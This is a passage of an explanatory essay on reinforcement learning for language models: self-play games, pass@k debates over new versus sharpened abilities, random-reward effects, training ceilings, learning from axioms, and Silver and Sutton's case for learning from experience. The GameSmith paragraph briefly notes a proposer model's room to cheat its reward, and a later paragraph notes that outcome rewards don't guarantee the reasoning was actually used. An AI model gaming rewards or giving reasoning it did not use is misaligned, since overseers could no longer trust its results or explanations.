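- **Kuhn poker,** in which each player gets one card from a deck of three and there is a single round of betting.
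- **Simple Negotiation,** in which the players trade resources that they value differently.

The model writes a chain of thought before each move. The rules of the game determine who has won, and nobody supplies problems or answers.

SPIRAL uses REINFORCE with no search, as the second stage of the original AlphaGo's training did. Liu and colleagues adjust each result by subtracting the average for that game and player position, since moving first is often an advantage. Without this correction, the model's chains of thought shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its scores on reasoning tests fell.

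Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether practice in games such as tic-tac-toe would improve reasoning elsewhere, so they tested the models on eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
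| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play beat imitation for every model, but the three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two that had already had further training gained only 2.0 and 1.4. Some of what the games taught must therefore overlap with what ordinary post-training provides. When Liu and colleagues trained a model against an opponent that moved at random, its performance collapsed. This suggests that the gains from self-play differ from those of some Qwen models, which improve even with random rewards.

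The researchers also looked for habits that might carry over from the games to mathematics. In Kuhn poker, a player with the lowest card can compare two cases: folding loses one chip, and calling a bet loses two. Many mathematics problems require the same case-by-case analysis. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, found this pattern in 72 percent of the games late in training and in 71 percent of the mathematics solutions. Calculations of expected value, another habit that poker rewards, appeared in 78 percent of the games but only 28 percent of the solutions. These figures show that the patterns occur in both places, but they don't prove that the games caused them.

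An opponent can keep raising the difficulty only while players still have room to improve at the game. Players have never reached that limit in Go, but two players who have mastered tic-tac-toe draw every time. The skills learned from the three games also overlap. Training on Kuhn poker alone brought the 4-billion-parameter model to 43.4 percent, only 1.1 points below training on all three.

*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore has language models write new games. This brings back a proposer but gives it much less room to cheat. A fixed program handles the rewards and hidden information, and the model writes only the rules, such as which moves are legal and who has won. A second model then writes its own version of the game from the same description, and *GameSmith* rejects the game if the two versions ever give different results. The proposer also earns nothing for confusing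 anyone, because the reward goes to whoever wins.

The process produced 26 new games. Li and colleagues expanded these and SPIRAL's three games into 336 variants with different rules, board sizes or notation. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model's play in these games, which raised its average score on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5 to 62.5 percent. Imitating play in only SPIRAL's three games raised it to 60.6 percent. Self-play then raised the first model's score from 62.5 to 64.9 percent.

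Most of the gain thus came from imitating a stronger model. The games weren't essential to that part, since training on an equal amount of the larger model's ordinary reasoning, with no games in it, brought the score to 60.8 percent. The new games added 1.7 points, and self-play added another 2.4.

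## Does the training create new abilities or sharpen those of the base model?

AlphaZero's network started with random weights, so everything it could do came from training. Language models are harder to judge, because the base model has already learned from a great deal of mathematics and code. If the base model solves a problem in 2 percent of its attempts and reinforcement learning raises that to 90 percent, the trained model is far more useful, but it has not solved anything that the base model couldn't. Researchers usually test whether an ability is new by giving the base model more attempts.

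### One attempt or 256

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 20 percent of its attempts and the second in 2 percent. After training, the model solves the first in 90 percent of its attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts at each problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
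| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 8 | 49% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | Nearly 100% | 50% |

After training, the model reliably solves one of the two problems but no longer solves the other. With one attempt, it does about four times as well as the base model. The base model overtakes it at nine attempts and almost always solves both problems with 256.

The top row matters more to someone who wants a single answer. The bottom row is better evidence of what each model can solve, though it can't prove that a model is incapable of something. A model that solves a problem in 0.1 percent of attempts will fail all 256 attempts about 77 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues also point out that even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. The test can therefore show only whether training makes a solution achievable within a realistic number of attempts.

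### Base models catch up

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after verifiable-reward training on three kinds of task:

| Task | Main starting models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 8B | Six sets, from school problems to AIME |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench and two easier sets |
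| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

The trained models scored higher when each model had one attempt per problem. The base models caught up and then passed them after tens to hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME, one trained model led by nearly 30 points at one attempt but lost that lead as the number of attempts grew.

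In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues followed one 7-billion-parameter model through training on 2,000 competition problems:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

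Over the last 300 steps, single-attempt accuracy rose 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, so much of the later learning was probably specific to the training problems. Pass@256 fell throughout.

The lists of solved problems show the same pattern. On the 30 AIME problems of 2024, the same base model solved 23 at least once. A different trained version of it solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved one that its base model had not, but failed to solve four that its base model had.

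AlphaGo showed a similar trade-off in 2016, when reinforcement learning made its policy better at playing without search but less useful for suggesting moves to the search.

Yue and colleagues blame the enormous number of possible answers. A model can explore them only by sampling from what it already tends to write, and an answer far from that is usually nonsense and earns no reward. They also tested a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and it solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. This control shows that pass@k can detect a wider range of abilities when training produces one.

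Most of these models were small and trained only briefly. In their December 2025 talk, Yue and colleagues added a preliminary test of Mistral's Magistral Medium, a much stronger model, and found the same pattern.

### Problems gained and lost

An average can hide changes in which problems a model solves. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared the base and trained models problem by problem, with up to 16,384 attempts at each. It counted a problem as gained if only the trained model solved it and as lost if only the base model did.

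| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

ProRL matters most here because its developers at Nvidia designed it to answer the complaint that earlier training was too short. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours of training on a mixture of reasoning tasks, with several measures to keep training stable. ProRL's developers reported that the model had found new solution strategies. Four of them also worked on *The Invisible Leash?*, so that paper's less favorable result doesn't come from a rival group.

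Some of ProRL's gains look like new abilities. On three kinds of puzzle, the first version of the model kept its lead over the base model up to the largest number of attempts tested. More often, training made existing solutions reliable. On a hard graph-coloring task, one-attempt accuracy rose from 12 to 96 percent, but both models reached 100 percent within 2,048 attempts. On an animal leg-counting task, ProRL scored 28 percent to the base model's 4 percent with one attempt, but 30 percent to the base model's 40 percent with 1,024.

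The raw counts make the losses look worse than they are, because ProRL-1.5B-v2's base model had already solved 2,563 of the 3,404 problems. After training, the model no longer solved 6.8 percent of those, but it solved 5.7 percent of the remaining 841. In mathematics alone, it lost 4.4 percent of the problems the base model had solved and gained 6.6 percent of the rest.

Chance also affects which column a problem falls in. If each model solves a problem about once in 4,096 attempts, then nearly half the time only one of them will solve it when each gets 4,096 attempts. This could easily explain the difference between 16 and 23 for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, but not the difference between 48 and 175 for ProRL.

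### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program making 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64 percent chance of hitting the right answer at least once, so a base model that catches up with the trained model at 1,024 attempts may just be guessing.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained from it on 17,000 mathematics problems. A smaller language model checked each chain of thought several times, and the researchers inspected some disputed cases themselves.

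The base model caught up with the trained model on the ordinary measure, as usual, but on the stricter one the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on two easier tests, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for answers can improve reasoning. Suppose that sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90 percent of the time and unsound reasoning 10 percent, and that the model reasons soundly in 20 percent of its attempts. The average reward is then 0.26 and the standard deviation about 0.44. In a large group, GRPO gives a sound attempt an average advantage of (0.90 − 0.26) / 0.44, or about +1.5, and an unsound one about −0.4. Training therefore favors sound reasoning even though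 the checker scores only the final answer. But this argument holds only if the model already reasons soundly some of the time, so it doesn't explain how training could create that ability.

The guessing objection weakens every comparison that relies on AIME at very large numbers of attempts, but it doesn't refute Yue and colleagues' results. They took the hardest AIME problems that their 7-billion-parameter base model had solved, removed those that were easy to guess, and read the chains of thought behind the right answers to the rest. Five of the six clear cases had at least one sound solution. They also found the same crossover in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

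But the results in programming are mixed. Wen and colleagues found that Nemotron 7B kept its lead over its starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench, even when both models had many attempts at each problem. The outcome seems to depend on the model and its training.

A sound chain of thought doesn't prove that the model used it to reach its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding answers alone doesn't ensure that a model's written reasoning can be checked or that its answer depends on that reasoning.

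### Tasks the base model almost always fails

Work from 2026 suggests that training is most likely to expand the range of problems a model can solve where the base model starts out very weak. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B on 48,000 mathematics problems. Pass@1,024 usually fell on mathematics tests. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and its pass@1,024 from 34 to 51 percent. BoxNet was also one of the three puzzles on which ProRL had kept its lead.

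The direction of the change on a given task also varied with the training data and the model. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training, the change in its pass@1,024 on a programming test reversed. The same mathematics training moved Qwen's and Gemma's results on AIME 2025 in opposite directions.

*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains. Ordinary GRPO raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate at sorting words alphabetically from 1.3 to 53.3 percent. The training did not necessarily create a new ability. If the base model's successes were spread evenly over the problems, 256 attempts at each would have solved about 97 percent of them. The base model also reached 8.7 percent without any GRPO training when the prompt included a few worked examples.

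Q, a terse programming language used in finance, was a harder test. The starting model had trained on Q code but solved none of the problems. GRPO raised the share of valid programs from 3 to 89 percent, but the model still solved only 5 percent of the problems. Agashe and colleagues then put worked examples into some of the training prompts and gradually removed them. The model trained this way solved 26.3 percent without any examples in the prompt.

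Outside help had a similar effect in mathematics. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary training lowered their average pass@256 by 0.5 points. The researchers also tried an alternative with three rounds. In each round, they found problems at the edge of the model's ability, trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. So few solutions can't have taught the models much mathematics directly, but they could have made some correct attempts likely enough for GRPO to reinforce.

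The other way past the base model's limits is to combine skills it already has. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on solvable parts of a task can build long lines of reasoning that the base model didn't have. If a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 40 percent of the time, it can do every step but will solve the whole problem only about once in 10,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90 percent, it will solve the whole problem about 35 percent of the time.

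This makes the distinction between creating abilities and sharpening them less clear. AlphaZero also improved in small steps, each making slightly better play reachable in the next round. A language model's gains could accumulate in the same way if it always had problems just beyond its current ability.

### A few different decisions

Sharpening can mean making a model more likely to write what it already writes most often, or more likely to write what a checker accepts. Suppose a model uses a correct method 10 percent of the time and a wrong one 90 percent. A standard way to strengthen its existing tendencies is to raise both probabilities to a power and rescale them. With the fourth power, the correct method's share falls below 0.02 percent. Training with a checker would instead make the correct method more likely.

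Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested two methods on Qwen3-4B. Strengthening the base model's preferences helped a little on MATH-500, a set of fairly easy competition problems, but did not consistently help on AIME. Training on verifiable rewards raised the model's pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent.

They then ran the two models side by side. The base model wrote the answer, but they used the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed about the most likely next token. This happened at only about 4 percent of tokens, yet accuracy rose to 18.4 percent, a rise equal to 90.5 percent of the full gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, was enough on its own to produce 35 percent of the gain.

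So the base model could carry out most of the solution when steered at the right moments. But a single token can change everything after it, and the combined system's answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's. At 256 attempts, the combined system solved 67.5 percent of the problems and the trained model 61.4 percent, which suggests that accuracy can improve without a loss of variety.

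Cheng and colleagues compared whole methods instead of tokens. Across 240 questions, training reduced the average number of methods per question from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, the base model compared pairs of positions directly every time, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used binary search, which is usually much faster. This change is useful, but 16 answers are too few to show that a method is new, because one that the base model used 5 percent of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44 percent of the time.

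Evidence from inside the network also points to limited changes. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) tracked which attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, mattered for solving problems. Training on worked solutions brought many new heads into use, and most stayed in use. Training with GRPO brought in relatively few, many of which later fell out of use, and mainly improved how the model used its existing heads.

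### Improvement from random rewards

Training with rewards that carry no information provides surprising evidence about base models. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when researchers assigned rewards at random, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025.

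Random rewards favor right and wrong answers equally often, so in the simplest form of GRPO the updates should cancel out on average. Researchers disagree about why they didn't:

- **Habits.** GRPO's clipping may tilt the updates towards what the model already tends to do. This model often reasons by writing code, which happens to help with mathematics.
- **Memory.** The model may have seen the test. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6 percent of MATH-500, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.
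- **General strength.** *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes training on problems that don't appear in Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. Its explanation is that clipped random updates mainly change how varied the model's answers are.

The starting score may also have understated the base model's ability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that the standard chat format sharply reduced the base model's accuracy, so part of the later improvement may have come from the model getting used to the unfamiliar format. A version of the model that had already learned to follow instructions gained very little.

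All these explanations attribute the improvement to the base model, since the rewards contained nothing to learn from. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes using random-reward training to measure how much unused ability a model has. The same training would have done nothing for AlphaZero, whose random starting network had no useful behavior to bring out. A higher score on an old test is therefore weak evidence that a language model, especially a Qwen model, learned anything from the checker.

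### Ceilings in training curves

If training only made existing solutions more reliable, progress should eventually stop. Khatri and colleagues looked for such limits by fitting a curve to the pass rate *R* after an amount of computation *C*:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

Here *R₀* is the starting pass rate, *A* is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20 percent with a ceiling of 60 percent, C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours, and *B* is 2. It reaches 40 percent after 10,000 GPU-hours, 52 after 20,000, 58 after 40,000 and 59 after 80,000, so further computation can add only about one more percentage point.

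Khatri and colleagues fitted one of these curves to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a training run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. The test problems resembled the training problems, which makes prediction easier.

But each ceiling depends on the model, the set of problems and the training method. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised one estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Longer answers and larger batches of problems also raised it. A much larger model exceeded the 8-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation. Self-Guided Self-Play's higher ceiling in Lean suggests that new problems can help too.

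The ceiling also applies to accuracy at one attempt, not to the range of problems a model can solve in many. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, the trained model solved 28.3 percent of new problems at the first attempt after 450 steps, while the base model had solved 69.1 percent within 256 attempts. Training could therefore have added another 40 points or so without the model solving anything the base model couldn't solve in 256 attempts, so a curve that is still rising isn't evidence of new abilities.

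Researchers also cannot always predict a ceiling from early results. Cheng and colleagues fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of training, one with a ceiling and one that rises by the same amount each time computation doubles, and both fitted almost equally well. When training continued to step 350, the model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. They also cite Meta's April 2026 report on its model Muse Spark, whose training scores rose without levelling off, though they must eventually do so because no score can exceed 100 percent.

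The 2025 finding that ordinary training on mathematics rarely widens the range of problems a model can solve has held up in 2026 experiments on small and medium-sized models. But those experiments contradict the broader claim that the base model sets a fixed limit, because several models exceeded that limit on tasks where they started out weak or had a little outside help. The effect on the largest models is much harder to tell. Some have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but outsiders can't give their base models thousands of attempts at the same problems to find out what reinforcement learning added.

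## Could such training succeed without human text?

AlphaGo Zero trained without human games and became stronger than AlphaGo Master, whose training began with them. For a language model, the equivalent step would be to skip pretraining and start reinforcement learning from random weights, but the model would then face an obstacle that AlphaGo Zero didn't.

### Why random text earns no reward

Suppose that a model with random weights has to write a proof of 100 tokens, choosing each one from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of possible strings is

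50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

A theorem usually has many valid proofs, but too few for random attempts to find one. Even if 10¹⁰⁰ of the strings were valid proofs, random attempts would succeed about once in 10³⁷⁰ tries. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote about 5 million answers during training. With that many attempts, a blank model would fail every time, so GRPO would have nothing to reinforce.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go from random play even though the game has around 10³⁶⁰ possible lines of play, so the size of the space isn't the whole problem. But the rules of Go allow only a few hundred moves at each turn, and one player wins even when both play badly, whereas a model trained with a proof checker gets no reward until it produces a valid proof.

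Pretraining makes up most of the distance. The chance of writing one particular 100-token proof depends on how likely the model is to choose each correct token:

| Probability of each correct token | Chance of writing the proof |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 (random weights) | 1 in 10⁴⁷⁰ |
| 50% | 1 in 10³⁰ |
| 90% | 1 in 38,000 |
| 95% | 1 in 170 |

At 95 percent, reinforcement learning has successes to reinforce. Pretraining supplies these first successes as well as the language. Without it, the model couldn't read the question, and it would have to learn from rewards of 1 and 0 both what "remainder" means and how to find one.

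Guessing can earn rewards on problems with short answers, but those rewards would not teach a blank model to solve new problems. If the model could print only whole numbers from 0 to 999, it would get an AIME problem right about once in a thousand tries. The rewards would teach it only which number goes with which question.

The "zero" systems of 2025 don't test whether such training could succeed without human text. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used no human examples of reasoning and Absolute Zero used no human-written problems, but both started from models pretrained on human text.

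### Mathematics from axioms

Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, came much closer to starting from nothing. Their system, MINIMO, is a language model that begins with random weights and receives only the axioms of a subject. They tested it on propositional logic, the arithmetic of natural numbers, and group theory. The model proposes statements and then acts as both the policy and the value function in a Monte Carlo tree search for their proofs.

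MINIMO avoids the string problem by giving the model only valid options. As the model composes a statement, a program works out which tokens could come next in a well-formed one, and the model chooses among those. Fewer than 10 percent of its attempts fail to produce a statement within 150 tokens. For proofs, an environment called Peano lists the legal steps from each position, and the model only ranks them. If there were 20 legal steps each time, a four-step proof would be one of 160,000 sequences, few enough to search.

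This makes a proof much more like a game of Go, and the untrained model could prove around 10 to 20 percent of its first statements. The model would normally learn nothing from the many failed searches, so Poesia and colleagues relabeled them. If the model tries to prove that 2 + 1 = 0, it will fail, but it may prove that 2 + 1 = 3 along the way. MINIMO then treats the attempt as a successful proof of the second statement. Each round of searching produced hundreds of new true statements this way.

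The system also measures how likely each proof is under the current policy. It labels the least likely 10 percent of proofs "hard" and the most likely half "trivial", trains the model to write statements that match these labels, and then asks it for hard ones. As the policy improves, statements that were hard become easy, so new statements must be harder to earn the "hard" label. Without relabeling, the model ended up proposing only easy statements in all three subjects.

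MINIMO went through five rounds of 200 statements each. The proofs of its own statements got longer:

| Subject | Average steps, first round | Average steps, last round | Longest proof, first round | Longest proof, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group theory | 2.67 | 5.00 | 4 | 9 |
| Propositional logic | 2.75 | 4.21 | 5 | 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 | 3.35 | 4 | 7 |

It also got better at proving theorems that people had chosen, although it never trained on them. The test covered 35 results from a classic logic textbook and 10 levels of the Natural Number Game, which introduces beginners to Lean. Only the final version could prove that (*n* + 1) + *m* = (*n* + *m*) + 1, which requires induction on *m*.

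So learning from axioms alone can work. But MINIMO could prove little harder than a beginner's exercise, in the same month that AlphaProof solved the hardest problem of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experiment was small, and more computation would surely have improved the results, though the gains were already shrinking in the last rounds.

The more serious limit is that MINIMO starts every proof from the axioms and can't build on what it has already proved. With 20 legal steps at each point, there are about 4 × 10¹⁵ possible sequences of 12 steps. If the system knew which lemmas to look for, it could instead search for three lemmas of four steps each, which would take fewer than half a million sequences plus a little work to combine them. Mathematicians find useful lemmas and definitions and then state deeper results in terms of them. MINIMO mostly made its statements harder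 by making them longer. One of its last statements in group theory says that if *e* = (*g*⁻¹)², then *e*² = *e*(*e*(*e*((*g*⁻¹)²))), where *e* is the element that changes nothing. The proof takes nine steps, but mathematicians would have no use for the theorem. The proposers in later self-play systems had much the same problem.

Poesia and colleagues mention two other systems that trained without human proofs. TacticZero learned from scratch by reinforcement learning, but people wrote its problems. AlphaGeometry, DeepMind's olympiad geometry system, trained on hundreds of millions of problems and solutions that a program had generated from the axioms of geometry. It did very well, so human proofs evidently aren't essential for olympiad geometry. However, the program that generated this data contained a solver built specifically for geometry, which encodes a great deal of human knowledge.

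### "Welcome to the Era of Experience"

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, make the best-known case against relying on human data in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that imitation can make a system competent at many things but probably can't make it superhuman at the most important ones. Most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system, they say, has already been used or soon will be, and none of it contains theorems that nobody has discovered.

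In "Welcome to the Era of Experience," David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They say a system that keeps improving will soon outgrow any fixed method of generating training data. Their example is AlphaProof, which was first trained on about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million of its own.

This is a ratio of a thousand to one, but it doesn't show that the smaller part was unnecessary. AlphaProof's network had also been pretrained before it saw those proofs, and people had written most of the problems it worked on.

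Silver and Sutton expect such systems, unlike chatbots, to learn over months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation, to act in the world through more than text, and to be rewarded according to the consequences of their actions. An expert who reads a cake recipe can only guess whether it is good, whereas someone who eats the cake can report how it tasted. If the expert's opinion sets the reward, the system can't discover a recipe that the expert underrates.

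They also doubt that human language is the best medium for thought. A system trained to reason like people 1,000 years ago might have explained physical events in religious terms, and one trained on the ideas of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past these ideas by making predictions and running experiments. A model that only imitates human reasoning would inherit its errors and have no way to find them.

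This is a good argument for testing ideas against the world but a weaker one for removing human text. Newton's mechanics was wrong in places, yet physicists reached its successors by starting from it. Silver and Sutton seem to accept something similar, since they write that a small amount of human data may make a large amount of independent learning possible, and they count DeepSeek's reasoning models among the signs that the shift to learning from experience has begun. They also concede that the game-playing systems never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to the open-ended real world. They call for experience to outweigh human data, which is compatible with pretraining.

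### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver's London-based company, Ineffable Intelligence, rejects human data more firmly than the essay does. It plans to build what it calls a superlearner, which would discover all knowledge through its own experience, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs. Huang and Lin of Sequoia Capital promise "No pre-training" in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, but Sequoia has invested in the company, so their article is partly a sales pitch. Sequoia Capital's *Ineffable Intelligence* also describes a system that doesn't rely on human data.

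The company has plenty of money to try. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in European history. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). By September it had hired four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues, three of whom had worked on AlphaStar, a system for the video game StarCraft II. News of the company has so far been about funding, computers and staff, so its existence is evidence that Silver and the investors believe such training could succeed, but not that they are right.

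Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with Khurram Javed, a former student. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Sutton as saying that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, the lab aims to eventually build a trillion-parameter agent that keeps learning and planning as it acts and uses only 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain.

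Oak Lab's central idea is the "big world hypothesis", that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's knowledge will therefore always be approximate, and the agent has to keep correcting it while it works. In their interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They also think they can solve catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills as they learn new ones. The lab's first research post compared a learning method called NetworkIDBD with stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. This early work is about how a network should update its weights, and is a long way from an agent that learns mathematics or language by itself.

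Oak Lab would also give up AlphaZero's perfect simulator, its self-generated training games and its separate training phase. If Sutton is right about big worlds, none of these will be enough outside games. His approach, like AlphaZero's, doesn't depend on human data, but he isn't trying to revive AlphaZero's method.

### Sutton's objection to language models

Sutton explained his doubts about language models in a 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*. Patel suggested that imitating human text gives a model a good prior, meaning reasonable initial beliefs about how to approach problems. The model then gets some answers right, and reinforcement learning can build on those.

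Sutton replied that a prior is a first guess at the truth, so there must be some way to find out what the truth is. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, and experience can correct a bad guess. A model that predicts text has no such goal. It learns what a person would say in a situation, which Sutton considers different from learning what will happen next. An ordinary conversation gives it no sign that it should have said something else.

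Patel then brought up the models that had won gold at the mathematical olympiad, which do seem to have the goal of solving problems. Sutton said that mathematics is different because it is more like computation or planning, and a system doing mathematics can have the goal of finding a proof. This is a large concession, because by Sutton's own definition human knowledge can be a genuine prior wherever something can check it, and verifiable-reward training includes a checker. His objection in principle is strong against models that only imitate and against reinforcement learning in areas with no clear reward, but weak against training on checkable mathematics.

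He also appeals to history, telling Patel that starting with human knowledge and adding more scalable methods later "has always turned out to be bad" in practice, although nothing prevents researchers from doing it. He speculates that people become committed to the human knowledge and that those who rely on experience and computation then overtake them.

Go partly supports him. AlphaGo Zero's final rating was 327 points above Master's, so its expected score against Master was about 87 percent. But Master was already superhuman despite starting from human data. By Noam Brown's account, learning without human knowledge didn't work very well in StarCraft. Such learning seems to depend on whether an untrained system can succeed by chance, which is easy in Go and almost impossible when writing proofs as free text.

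### The ladder

The opposing view is that a system can use pretraining to get started and then no longer need it. Patel told Sutton that people who hold this view also expect most future computation to go into learning from experience, but think language models are the place to start.

Patel supported this with the work of the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. A person in the Arctic can't work out alone how to find a seal, catch it and prepare it safely. Each generation has to copy its elders and then make small improvements. Sutton agreed with the account but called this copying a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals. He thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

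For mathematics, Henrich's point looks more important than Sutton allows. MINIMO could learn by trial and error, but it stalled because it lacked the accumulated lemmas and definitions that a student gets from a textbook. A system could in principle build such a library for itself. In the 1970s, a program called Automated Mathematician arrived at the idea of prime numbers and conjectured that every whole number above 1 has a unique factorization into primes. But it couldn't prove its conjectures, and it evaluated them using principles its designer had supplied.

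The ladder view holds that models need human text to get started but can then leave it behind. The first claim is hard to dispute for models that write free text. The second is much less certain, because ordinary training on mathematics has seldom taken small models beyond what their base models could already do with many attempts.

### Experiments that could decide between them

Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to do even better than pretrained models, so another success by a pretrained model wouldn't refute him. Brown already accepts that learning from scratch could work in principle, and a somewhat stronger MINIMO would be consistent with that view.

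The most informative experiment would adapt the contest between AlphaGo Zero and Master to formal mathematics. Two provers would get the same network, search and amount of computing, and both could keep the theorems they proved as lemmas. One would start from a pretrained model and the other from random weights and a list of legal steps. The pretrained prover would certainly lead at first. The test would be whether the other ever caught up on theorems that neither had trained on, as AlphaGo Zero passed Master within 40 days. If the prover that started from random weights did so with a practical amount of computing, it would be the best evidence yet for Sutton's view. If it stayed far behind, that would mean human text provides more than help with the first few successes.

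A cheaper experiment would vary the amount of text. Researchers could pretrain three models, one on a full collection, one on a tenth of it and one on a hundredth, and then give each the same reinforcement learning until it stopped improving. If pretraining only gets reinforcement learning started, the models should end up at about the same level. If the model with the most text finished highest, it would still be drawing on that text. If a model with less text finished highest, that would be the real parallel to AlphaGo Zero, and would suggest that human habits were holding back the models with more text. The model with the least text might also never produce a correct answer, as Brown expects of a model like GPT-2, and that would show roughly how much text reinforcement learning needs to get started.

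## Do gains on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended ones?

DeepMind wanted to build a general learner but mostly built specialists. A language model can attempt almost any task in text, but it could still become a specialist if training on mathematics and code did little to improve its other abilities.

The real test is open-ended work, such as planning a research project. Suppose a scientist has a year and a small team to find out why a language model answers the same question differently in different languages, and asks an AI model for a plan. This task has three features that define an open-ended task:

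- **No agreed end state.** Good scientists would disagree about which plan is best, and even about what would count as having answered the question.
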